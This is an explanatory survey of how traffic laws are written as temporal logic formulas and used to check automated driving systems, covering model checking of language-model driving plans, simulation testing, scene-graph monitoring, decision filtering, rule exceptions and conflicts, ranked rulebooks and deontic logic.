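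An illustration in the paper shows how a rule can fit the data and still make little sense. The original rule predicts success if the car is moving and the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. One run fails at a distance of 4.2, and a nearly identical run succeeds at 4.0. Lowering the threshold to 4.1 makes the rule fit both runs, but the revised rule predicts success only when the car is very close to the vehicle ahead. Before using such a rule, an engineer should find out why a shorter gap would help.

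### What a reviewer has to decide

Reviewers can't reliably check a formula just by reading it. *STL* (2023) concludes from experiments with people that temporal logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. Reviewers can check formulas better with example drives and plain English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests pairing language models with ltl2timeline, a tool that shows formulas as timelines.

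For the Virginia rule, a reviewer has to decide how long a driver may take to pull over. The statute sets no time limit, so even a better language model could only guess at one. The reviewer could choose a fixed limit, or add a proposition that is true when traffic leaves room to pull over, but then someone has to define how much room is enough.

The reviewer also has to check whether the list of propositions covers everything the law distinguishes. If the list has only *aggressive driving*, comparing drafts will not recover the separate offences. When two drafts give different results for the same drive, which one is right is a legal question. A language model can suggest an answer, but a lawyer should confirm it, especially if the formula will later be used as a safety rule for checking others.

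Engineers can keep the drives a lawyer has judged, with the verdicts, and test later versions of the formula against them. For section 46.2-829, the collection should include a drive in which the car pulls over after the ambulance has passed and one in which the ambulance turns off before the car has time to stop.

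## How is a driving system checked against the formulas?

Engineers use temporal logic formulas to check driving systems in four main ways. They check a driving plan against a model of traffic, search simulations for violations, monitor a drive as it happens, or block decisions that would break a rule. These methods differ in how much of the range of possible driving they cover.

| Use | What the program examines | What a good result shows |
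|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every run of a plan in a model of the world | The plan never violates the formula, if the model leaves nothing out |
| Test generation | A limited number of simulated drives | Those drives contain no violation |
| Monitoring | One drive | The drive contains no violation so far |
| Filtering decisions | Everything the car could do in the next few seconds | The chosen action appears safe and legal, if the predictions about other traffic are right |

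### Model checking a driving plan

Yang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used model checking to grade driving plans generated by Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Their 15 formulas include the pedestrian rule that a car can satisfy by stopping after a collision.

The researchers first asked the model for the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light. A second prompt made it rephrase the steps using ten fixed propositions, such as "car from left", and four actions (stop, go straight, turn left and turn right). The plan for the right turn was roughly:

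1. Watch the traffic light.
2. If it is green, go straight.
3. Look for a car from the left.
4. If there is none, look for a pedestrian on the right.
5. If there is none, turn right.

A program turned this list into an automaton, called the controller, with one state per step. The researchers supplied a second automaton, the world model, which describes what can happen around the car. Each of its states is a combination of propositions that can be true together, and its transitions are the changes that can occur. For example, a traffic light can go from green to yellow but not directly from green to red.

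The model checker NuSMV then searches the product of the two automata, in which each state pairs a state of the world with a step of the plan. At every move, the controller reads the current state of the world and acts, and the world changes in any way the model allows. The search therefore covers cases where another car arrives at any point in the plan.

NuSMV found a failure in the right-turn plan. The ego vehicle looks left, sees no car, and then looks for a pedestrian. Meanwhile, the light turns red and a car arrives from the left. The plan doesn't include a second look to the left, so the ego vehicle turns into the other car's path. This violates G((car_left ∨ ped_right) → ¬turn_right). Yang and colleagues argue that a person reading the plan would be unlikely to notice the problem.

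They used the results to train the model. For each task, they sampled several plans, counted how many formulas each one satisfied, and paired plans with different counts. They then trained the model on about 3,000 pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and usually relies on human ratings. The share of formulas satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, or from 9 to about 14 of the 15 formulas, so many plans probably still failed at least one.

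In the fine-tuned plan for the right turn, the vehicle looks for cars and pedestrians in the same step. The plan satisfies all 15 formulas, but it doesn't have the vehicle wait for a green light or stop before turning on red, and none of the formulas covers this.

Training also removed a useful precaution. The original plan for a left turn waited for a green left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear. It failed one formula, presumably because the light could change during the second wait. The fine-tuned plan passes all 15 formulas but no longer checks for oncoming cars. Counting the formulas passed also gives each one the same weight, so hitting a pedestrian lowers a plan's score only as much as failing to set off on green.

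The researchers prove that if the world model contains every change that can happen in the real system, any formula that holds for the product also holds for the real system. This condition is hard to meet. An engineer can avoid missing transitions by connecting every state of the world to every other, but this takes more computing time and makes plans fail because of traffic that could never occur. It also doesn't account for things that have no proposition. For example, none of the ten propositions represents a cyclist, so NuSMV cannot find a collision with one.

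The proof also assumes that the car looks and acts in the same step. In sample NuSMV code in the paper's appendix, the car acts one step after it looks. With that delay, another car could arrive from the left before the turn, and even the fine-tuned plan would violate the formula.

### Searching simulations for violations

A complete automated driving system is too complicated to model check in this way, so testers usually run it in a simulator and look for drives that violate a formula. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test two versions of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, against Chinese traffic law.

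Their formulas are written in a form of signal temporal logic and describe the scene from the driver's point of view. The variable *trafficLightAhead*, for instance, refers to whichever light the car is approaching, so the same formula works on any map. The researchers could write 57 of the 60 relevant provisions as formulas but could test only 24, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow signals.

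LawBreaker first lists the different ways to violate a formula. For example, a car can violate G((red ∨ amber) → ¬cross) by crossing on red or by crossing on amber, which gives two targets, F(red ∧ cross) and F(amber ∧ cross). For each target, the program then searches for a drive that satisfies it.

The search starts with 20 random scenes and scores each drive by its robustness for each target. A higher score means the drive came closer to a violation. The program favours the highest-scoring scenes, changes details such as the weather or other vehicles' positions and speeds, and runs the new scenes. It repeats this for 20 rounds.

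Apollo 5.0 violated 12 of the 24 provisions and Apollo 6.0 violated 14. The researchers attribute the difference to a deep learning model in version 6.0 that drives more aggressively. In one test, the light turned yellow when the car had already reached the stop line, and the car hesitated and then crossed on red. In another, the car misjudged its distance from a turning bus while overtaking and hit the bus. Apollo also drove fast in heavy rain and fog.

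The program generated 173 tests with both an accident and a violation, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. An accident and a violation in the same test may be unrelated, so these figures don't show how many accidents resulted from breaking the law.

Some driving that violates a formula is legal. The Chinese rule allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires a car with nothing in its way to be moving within two time steps. A car that sits at a green light with a clear path therefore counts as breaking the rule. Sun and colleagues list such cases separately as inefficient driving.

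LawBreaker's guided search was only slightly better than random testing. The 24 provisions can be violated in 82 ways. Across six combinations of scenario and Apollo version, LawBreaker found an average of 16 to 25 of these violations per run, while the same number of random tests found 15 to 24. The simulator gave Apollo the exact positions of other road users, so the tests could not reveal perception errors.

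### Generating tests that trigger a rule

A simulated drive says little about a conditional rule unless the rule's trigger occurs. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, give the example of overtaking a bicycle:

(behind ∧ safe ∧ F infront) → X(safe U infront)

If the car starts a safe distance behind the bicycle and later gets in front, the car must keep a safe distance until then. Drives without overtaking satisfy the formula but do not test it.

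STADA builds its tests from the left-hand side of the implication. It lists the distinct ways that side can become true and generates starting positions and routes that should lead to each one. During the simulation, it slows other vehicles that get ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those that fall behind, so they stay close enough to interact.

The researchers tested two neural driving agents, TransFuser++ and InterFuser, in the CARLA simulator on eight rules derived from Virginia's driving laws. They later added a relaxed version of one rule. STADA ran about 80 simulations for each agent. In the table, a range means the two agents gave different results.

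| Method | Ways of triggering a rule reached, out of 15 | Rules triggered at least once, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement of vehicles | 2–3 | 2 |
| Random placement, with ten times as many vehicles | 5 | 4 |
| ScenicNL, in which a language model writes the scene | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| STADA | 12 | 7 |

STADA surpassed the other methods' best result within about 12 simulations. The comparison with ScenicNL is weak because ScenicNL used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and produced working programs for only three of the eight rules.

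The table shows how often the tests triggered a rule, not how often the agents then broke it. An agent's driving behavior can also keep a rule from being tested. For a rule about overtaking in the opposing lane, STADA planned routes through that lane, but neither agent followed them.

The other rule that no method triggered has a flawed formula. The rule applies when two vehicles arrive at an intersection together, which the formula expresses with the next operator, X. At 20 frames per second, both vehicles therefore have to arrive within the same twentieth of a second. When the researchers replaced X with F, STADA triggered the rule with both agents, in one case with just 0.15 seconds between the two frames that the formula compares.

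Formulas can also control how difficult a test is. Zeng and colleagues' system writes scenarios from NHTSA crash descriptions, using separate clauses for the attacker, such as a car that brakes hard, and the ego vehicle. The attacker must create a danger for an ego vehicle that doesn't react. The ego vehicle must be able to avoid a crash by reacting 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes visible, which makes the test fair because a careful driver could pass it.

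Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on these scenarios than on the original scenes. The researchers then made the braking scenarios harder, so that an ego vehicle that had not yet reacted would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop in time. On 82 of these harder scenarios, one planner's failure rate (Flow Planner) rose from 14% to 57%. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds used in the test.

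### Monitoring a drive with scene graphs

Many of the propositions a monitor needs describe relations between objects, such as which car reached a junction first. A scene graph records these relations as edges, such as "ahead of" or "in lane", between vertices that stand for cars, lanes, stop signs and other objects. A program builds a new graph for each frame of sensor or simulator data.

SceneFlow, the specification language used for STADA's rules, defines propositions as queries on these graphs and combines them using LTLf. For instance, the query ego.aheadOf ∩ Bike ≠ ∅ tests whether the set of objects ahead of the ego vehicle contains a bicycle. According to Saha and colleagues, SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 properties in the traffic chapter of Virginia's code that apply to an automated driving agent.

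At a stop sign, the ego vehicle has to stop, wait for vehicles that arrived earlier, and then proceed. A program can translate an LTLf formula for this sequence into an automaton, which then serves as the monitor. A simplified version has five states:

| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Approaching | The car reaches the sign: go to "must stop" |
| Must stop | The car stops: go to "must wait". It turns off before the junction: go to "approaching". It enters the junction: go to "violation" |
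| Must wait | The earlier vehicles have gone: go to "may proceed". The car enters before then: go to "violation" |
| May proceed | The car has left the junction: go to "approaching" |
| Violation | Stay here |

The monitor only has to store its current state, so it can run for hours without keeping a record of the whole drive. But it can check a "must wait" rule only if it can track the same vehicle from one frame to the next. If a van arrived first, the ego vehicle has to wait for that particular van to leave. SceneFlow handles this with variables that refer to the same object throughout a sequence of graphs.

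Keeping track of objects is difficult in real recordings. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) modified SceneFlow to report when a formula is satisfied instead of violated, and used it to find situations such as cut-ins in 850 15-second recordings. The table gives F1 scores for how well the results agreed with those of a simpler program that used the dataset's own vehicle tracks and maps. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement.

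| Data in the scene graph | Cut-in from the right | Following within 60 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| With measured positions and speeds | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| With a detailed map as well | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| The same, but ignoring which vehicle it was | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The last two rows show that the program often found the right moment but named the wrong vehicle. Tracking errors also caused it to miss situations. If the tracking software gives a car a new label halfway through a manoeuvre, the formula treats it as two cars, and neither completes the sequence.

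The researchers also looked for school buses with their stop signs extended, using seven dashcam clips because the main dataset had no examples. They asked a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about each frame. It recognised an extended sign at some point in every clip, but the program matched only four of the seven stops closely enough to count. A monitor for the school-bus rule G(flashing → ¬pass) could miss a car that passed the bus while the sign went undetected.

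Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, object that SceneFlow's text queries require specialist knowledge and are hard to discuss with others involved in a project. They draw the required scene as a graph instead. Both of their examples come from NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash scenarios. In one, a car uses the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. They split this manoeuvre into five phases. While changing lanes, the car must stay at least 30 metres from the oncoming vehicle and 5 metres from the obstacle.

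Their algorithm searches the current scene graph for a part with the same structure as the drawing, then checks the distances. If it finds no such part, it reports a violation. A car on an empty road would fail the obstacle test unless another program decided when each drawing applies. The search can also become very slow as graphs grow, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits its use during a drive. Their implementation is only a proof of concept.

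### Blocking unsafe decisions

A monitor can report a violation only after it has happened. Lin and colleagues designed SanDRA to prevent violations by checking each decision before the car carries it out.

SanDRA prompts a language model with a written description of the scene for a ranked list of actions. Each action combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, move left or move right). A program translates the action into LTLf and combines it with German rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits. "Accelerate" becomes G(a > 0.2), where a is the acceleration in m/s².

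"Move left" becomes F G leftlane, which is true on a finite trace exactly when the car is in the left lane at the last step. SanDRA counts a car as being in a lane if any part of the car is in it, so a car that has only begun to cross the line at the last step satisfies the formula.

The program checks each action by reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the car could be in at each future step. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s². After one second, its front will be between 7 and 13 metres further on. If it accelerates at more than 0.2 m/s² throughout, its front will be more than 10.1 metres further on. If a lorry is stopped 10 metres ahead, none of these positions is free, so the program rejects "accelerate". "Decelerate" puts the car's front between 7 and 9.9 metres further on, so it passes the check for this moment.

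The program repeats this calculation for each step over the next few seconds. It tries the actions in the order the language model gave and accepts the first one that leaves at least one possible state at every step. If none does, or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

Calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger set. If the larger set is empty, the action is impossible under the predictions used. Otherwise, a trajectory planner still has to find a path that the car can drive.

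In one example, a car approaches a junction in a German town and the user tells it to "drive faster". GPT-4o first suggests moving right while accelerating, then moving right at a steady speed, and finally slowing down in the current lane. The first two would make the car hit the vehicle ahead. The third avoids a collision, but the car is already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. When SanDRA also checks the traffic rules, it rejects all three and stops the car.

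Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, in a motorway simulation. They did 30 six-second runs in each of three traffic settings. SanDRA predicted either the most likely paths of other vehicles or every movement they could make under its assumptions.

| System | Runs without a collision, by setting | Steps with no collision or rule violation, out of 30 | Steps in fail-safe mode |
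|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 8–12 | None |
| SanDRA, most likely paths, no traffic rules | 83%, 73%, 83% | 11–15 | 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely paths, with traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 20 | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements, no traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 13–17 | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements, with traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 20–21 | 26–27% |

The versions that considered all possible movements of other vehicles avoided every collision, even without the traffic rules. Each version drove for only nine minutes in total, so the runs are weak evidence of safety. The calculation is stronger evidence because it covers any behaviour that fits the assumptions about other vehicles, such as limits on how hard they can accelerate. The guarantee no longer applies if another driver violates those assumptions.

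Adding the traffic rules made the car obey the law more often, but it still broke a rule in about a third of the steps, partly because most simulations began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead. It had to brake first to open a gap, which also helps explain why it spent a quarter of the steps in fail-safe mode. In the collision-free runs, it covered 70 to 86 metres on average, compared with 95 to 117 metres for DiLu.

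The safety check averaged 0.033 seconds, but a complete decision took 5.56 seconds with GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds with a small Qwen3 model on a local computer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 77 metres in 5.56 seconds. The simulation required five decisions a second, so the simulated traffic must have paused while GPT-4o answered.

Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane in random order, without a language model, was faster than waiting for a model's answer. Checking them in a fixed order of preference might therefore also be faster than using a model and just as safe, but it would ignore requests such as "drive faster".

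## What happens when rules conflict or have exceptions?

Exceptions and conflicts need different treatment. An exception is a situation in which a rule does not apply, and an engineer can write it into the rule's formula. In a conflict, two rules apply and no available manoeuvre satisfies both, so someone has to decide which one the car should break. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, make a similar distinction between a rule that another rule overrides and a rule that a driver disobeys.

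### Exceptions to the school-bus rule

Massachusetts drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. The basic duty is G(flashing → ¬pass), the formula that a Waymo car in Atlanta violated before the company's school-bus recall. But the Massachusetts driver handbook allows drivers to pass a bus on the other side of a divided road. An engineer might add this exception as follows:

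G((flashing ∧ ¬divided) → ¬pass)

This exempts too much, because it also lets the car pass a bus that has stopped ahead of it on its own side of a divided road. The proposition has to describe where the bus is as well as the type of road. Let *across* be true when the bus is on the far side of a divided road:

G((flashing ∧ ¬across) → ¬pass)

A police officer may also wave traffic past the bus. Traffic codes commonly let an officer's directions override other rules, as the Texas stop-sign provision does. If *directed* means that an officer is telling the car to proceed, the formula becomes

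G((flashing ∧ ¬across ∧ ¬directed) → ¬pass)

Each exception adds a negated condition to the trigger, so the duty applies in fewer situations. The table shows the verdicts on four cars that pass a bus with its lights flashing, with the wrong verdicts in bold.

| Where the car passes the bus | Lawful? | No exceptions | Only ¬divided | ¬across and ¬directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided road | No | Violation | Violation | Violation |
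| Divided road, bus on the car's side | No | Violation | **No violation** | Violation |
| Divided road, bus on the far side | Yes | **Violation** | No violation | No violation |
| Undivided road, officer waves the car on | Yes | **Violation** | **Violation** | No violation |

A formula that omits an exception forbids lawful driving. In a monitor, this causes a false alarm that a reviewer can dismiss. In a planner that blocks illegal manoeuvres, it could make the car stop on a fast road for a school bus beyond the central barrier, which the drivers behind would not expect. Applying an exception wrongly is more dangerous. If the map shows a barrier that does not exist, the formula lets the car drive past children crossing the road.

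An officer can also order a car to wait when the bus rule would let it pass. This duty needs its own formula, such as G(held → ¬pass), because *directed* does not cover it.

Exceptions can also go on the right-hand side of the implication. Manas and Paschke do this for the German red-light rule, so that a car may cross the stop line to make way for an ambulance. In simplified form:

G((intersection ∧ red) → ((behindline ∧ stop) ∨ (ambulance_behind ∧ crossline)))

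(p ∧ ¬e) → q is equivalent to p → (q ∨ e), so the exception e can go on either side of the implication. But this exception is broad, because the formula does not require the car to cross slowly or only as far as the ambulance needs. It would allow a car with an ambulance behind it to drive straight through the junction.

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the same manoeuvre as a possible violation with mitigating circumstances. Working with the UK Highway Code, they argue that nobody can list every abnormal situation in advance. In their design, roadside cameras detect the violation, the car reports why it acted, and a separate program, the validator, decides whether to impose a penalty, much as a police officer or judge would. A monitor using the German formula reports nothing when the car makes way for the ambulance, whereas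 the validator reviews the event. That review depends on the quality of the evidence, though, and the car itself supplies the justification and the description of its surroundings.

### When no plan obeys every rule

*An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car stuck in a lane with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. French traffic rules forbid it to overtake. A human driver might wait a while, check that the opposite lane is empty, and cross the line anyway.

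Suppose a stopped truck is blocking the lane. Let *online* be true when any part of the car is on or over the solid line, and *past* when the car has got past the truck. The two requirements together are

G ¬online ∧ F past

While the truck stays where it is, no drive satisfies this formula. A car that waits violates F past, a car that crosses the line violates G ¬online, and a car that drives into the truck and stops there also violates F past. Because the formula is false in all three cases, it gives a planner no basis for ranking waiting above crashing. Robustness scores do not solve this either, because the result would depend on the units in which the engineer measures progress and line crossing.

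### Ranking the rules

One solution is to rank the rules and choose the plan that violates the important ones least. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this approach at the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess speed.

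A rulebook ranks rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The ranking can leave some rules unordered. For example, a car may be able to squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance, neither plan is better, and the developer may choose between them. In a simulation of this situation, the car stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher.

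If every rule has its own place in the ranking, two plans can be compared in lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. The plan with the lower violation score on the top rule is better, and the next rule matters only if there is a tie. Searching for the best plan under this order is a form of minimum-violation planning.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, apply it to a car behind a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The table shows their violation scores for five plans and the resulting order. The last column shows the effect of swapping the second and third rules.

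| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Order with progress above lane | Order with lane above progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1st | 2nd |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Pass without returning, slightly further ahead | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3rd | 4th |
| Stay in the lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4th | 1st |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5th | 5th |

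If progress ranks above lane keeping, the car should pass and return to its lane, but if lane keeping ranks higher, it should stay behind. Both rankings make the collision the worst outcome, which the plain conjunction could not do.

A lexicographic ranking never allows even a small violation of a higher rule to avoid a large violation of a lower one. If lane keeping outranks progress, the car stays behind the vehicle, even for an hour. To copy the French driver, an engineer would need a more detailed rule, such as G(online → (waited ∧ clear)), where *waited* becomes true after, say, 30 seconds behind the vehicle. That formula adds an exception the traffic code may not allow.

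### The 2026 planner

Halder and colleagues convert the ranked scores into a single number, which ordinary optimisation software can minimise. In the example, the number is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane. Passing and returning scores 5, staying behind scores 20, and hitting the vehicle scores 48. The lane score is at most 3, so it cannot outweigh one point of progress, and the two lower rules together cannot outweigh a collision.

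This only works with whole-number scores, so the method sorts violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h might fall into the same band as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls into a worse one. Without bands, a plan scoring 3.005 on a high-ranked rule would beat one scoring 3.006, even if the first plan did far worse on the next rule. The engineer has to choose the bands, and that choice can change which plan wins.

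Standard robustness counts only the worst moment of a violation, so the researchers replaced it with a measure that also includes the duration.

The researchers tested the planner with 12 ranked STL specifications on 1,750 traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time while holding the higher-ranked rules at their best values, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it did find one, the two methods' plans were nearly identical in quality. The test setup may partly explain the high failure rate, because the researchers ran the usual method with their own sampling program and discarded every sample that missed the best value already found for a higher-ranked rule.

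The planner planned only three seconds ahead and assumed that other road users kept a constant velocity. Planning took 0.38 seconds on average, so it would need to be faster to replan at every 0.2-second step. The planner has not yet been tested on real vehicles.

### Who decides which rule comes first?

Halder and colleagues use two different priority orders, neither of which comes from a traffic code. In the broken-down-vehicle example, progress outranks lane keeping. In the list of 12 specifications, lane keeping is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last, so a car using that list would probably stay behind the broken-down vehicle.

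In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, this choice affects how hard a simulated car crashes. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop in time. One is coming towards it in its own lane, on the wrong side of the road, and the other is in the opposite lane. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A company could therefore reduce its liability by choosing a ranking that makes the crash more severe.

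Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. They would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their own software had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. The only ranking they considered beyond discussion was human safety at the top.

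German law sets part of a ranking in Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, which requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. The section also covers the blocked lane, because a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition and propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve them. Halder and colleagues similarly recommend that a safety operator or a verification program approve any deliberate violation.

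NHTSA's voluntary guidance ranks progress above lane keeping when a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, but it doesn't change state traffic law. A car that crosses the line because its rulebook ranks progress higher has still broken the law, unless the state's code contains an exception. The car's log should therefore record the violation and the rule that took priority.

### Does law need a different logic?

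Some legal logicians object that temporal logic is the wrong tool for law because it describes what happens, whereas law also determines what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Deontic logic has operators for these ideas. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that legal duties differ from other constraints because people can violate them without making the system inconsistent. The law may also specify what a person must do after a violation, and may treat the matter as settled if they do it.

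Once a car violates G(flashing → ¬pass), which forbids passing a school bus while its lights are flashing, the formula stays false for the rest of the drive, whether the car stops as soon as it detects the bus or continues past the children. A second formula, such as G(breach → F[0,2] stopped), can require the car to stop within two seconds of the breach.

Governatori's main example is a fictional privacy law with three rules:

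- Nobody may collect personal data without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal data before looking at it makes up for the violation.
- Nobody may collect medical data unless they are permitted to collect personal data.

A company with no court order collects personal and medical data, then destroys the personal data. This makes up for collecting the personal data but not the medical data. About a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical data was illegal.

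Governatori translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". The ban on medical data became

G ¬personal → G ¬medical

The company did collect personal data, so the left-hand side is false and the implication is true. The other formulas are also true, so the company appears to have complied. A traffic rule with the same mistake might be G ¬enter_buslane → G ¬stop_in_buslane. A car that enters the bus lane illegally and then stops in it satisfies this formula.

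Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. An action can be permitted and never happen. They describe the violations directly in LTL:

F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

This formula is true if, at some point when there is no court order, someone collects medical data, or collects personal data and never destroys it. It correctly flags the company's conduct as a violation. Two other formulas describe full compliance and violations that someone has compensated for, and every trace satisfies exactly one of the three.

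Governatori had already conceded that the example shows only that one translation fails, and that LTL could represent the case another way. The remaining objection is that people must do the legal reasoning before they can write such formulas. Alechina and colleagues did that reasoning when they replaced "permitted to collect personal data" with "has a court order". If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to notice that the medical part of the formula needs changing too.

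### Exceptions in defeasible logic

Defeasible deontic logic keeps more of this reasoning in the rules themselves. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues use this logic for Queensland's overtaking rules in a paper from the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). Rule 140 forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. It becomes two rules and a priority:

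- Overtaking is forbidden.
- If the view is clear and overtaking is safe, overtaking is permitted.
- The permission overrides the ban.

Without the priority, the logic would draw no conclusion about a driver who meets both conditions.

Rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, which in Australia is the kerb side. It has exceptions for cyclists, multi-lane roads, vehicles turning right and several other cases. The researchers wrote these exceptions as seven permissions. To add an eighth, they would write one more rule and its priority, whereas in LTL an engineer would have to edit the trigger of the original formula.

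Exceptions written in this structure can still be wrong. Rule 141 lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe. The published version also requires a marked lane, apparently because the researchers reused a condition from another exception. On a road without marked lanes, their version forbids something the law allows, as the school-bus formula does without its exceptions.

Deontic logic can also handle duties that have become impossible. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) considers the rule that a car must not hit anyone from behind. If a collision becomes unavoidable through no fault of the car, G ¬hit is false whatever the car does. The paper rewrites the duty so that the car must not deliberately bring about a collision, which it can still fulfil. To handle this case, a temporal formula needs an extra proposition, as in G(avoidable → ¬hit),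 and a program must calculate whether the car could still have avoided the crash. The German yellow-light rule already works this way, since it forbids crossing only if the car could have stopped without braking too hard.

Temporal formulas with explicit exceptions are enough for checking recorded drives once someone has worked out what the law requires. Defeasible logic is more useful for keeping the rules up to date, especially where one provision depends on another. For example, rule 141 permits motorcyclists to overtake on the left while "lane filtering in compliance with section 151A", so amending that section also changes what rule 141 allows.

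Engineers could maintain the rules in defeasible logic and generate the temporal formulas from them. Governatori describes one way to convert them, which is to negate the condition of each exception and add the negation to the trigger of the general rule. This is how *across* and *directed* were added to the school-bus formula.

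## What can a satisfied formula not show about safety?

A car can satisfy every formula in its rule set and still drive dangerously. Even if a formula has the right meaning and exceptions, its result depends on the data used to evaluate its propositions, and the rule set covers only conduct that someone thought to write a rule about.

### When the camera is wrong

A car's own record satisfies G(red → ¬cross) if its camera never detects red, even if the car ran a red light. A work-zone formula likewise holds if the software misses the cones. Engineers can't find such errors by studying the formula, but they can measure how often the camera is wrong and calculate how that affects the rule.

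Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, did this for a simulated road of 65 cells with a pavement next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop at cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop. At every time step, a classifier labels the scene "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the car acts on the label:

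- "Pedestrian" makes it follow a plan for stopping at cell 56.
- "Object" makes it slow by one unit per step until it reaches speed 1.
- "Empty" makes it speed up to its maximum.

The classifier's error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of scene. In the main example, when a pedestrian is present, the classifier labels the scene correctly 10 times out of 15. It labels the scene as an object twice and as an empty pavement three times.

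The researchers use these rates to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. Each state combines the car's position and speed. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all labels that would cause that move. A program called Storm then calculates the chance that a run satisfies the LTL formulas.

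One case is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts at speed 10 and slows by one unit per step covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which uses up all the road before cell 56. It therefore has to slow down at every step. In the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both have that effect, but the last step requires "pedestrian". *Validating Perception Algorithms with High level Formal Requirements* (2021), the published version of the work, gives the chance of a correct stop as

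(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

A classifier that recognises two thirds of pedestrians gives this car a 9% chance of stopping correctly. A 99% chance would require a suitable label about 99.9% of the time at each of the ten steps. Slower cars are more likely to stop correctly because they have more chances to recover from a mistake.

Tuning the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians also produces more false alarms, so the car stops for objects, which violates the other requirement. On a real road, a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure of classifier performance cannot satisfy all the requirements.

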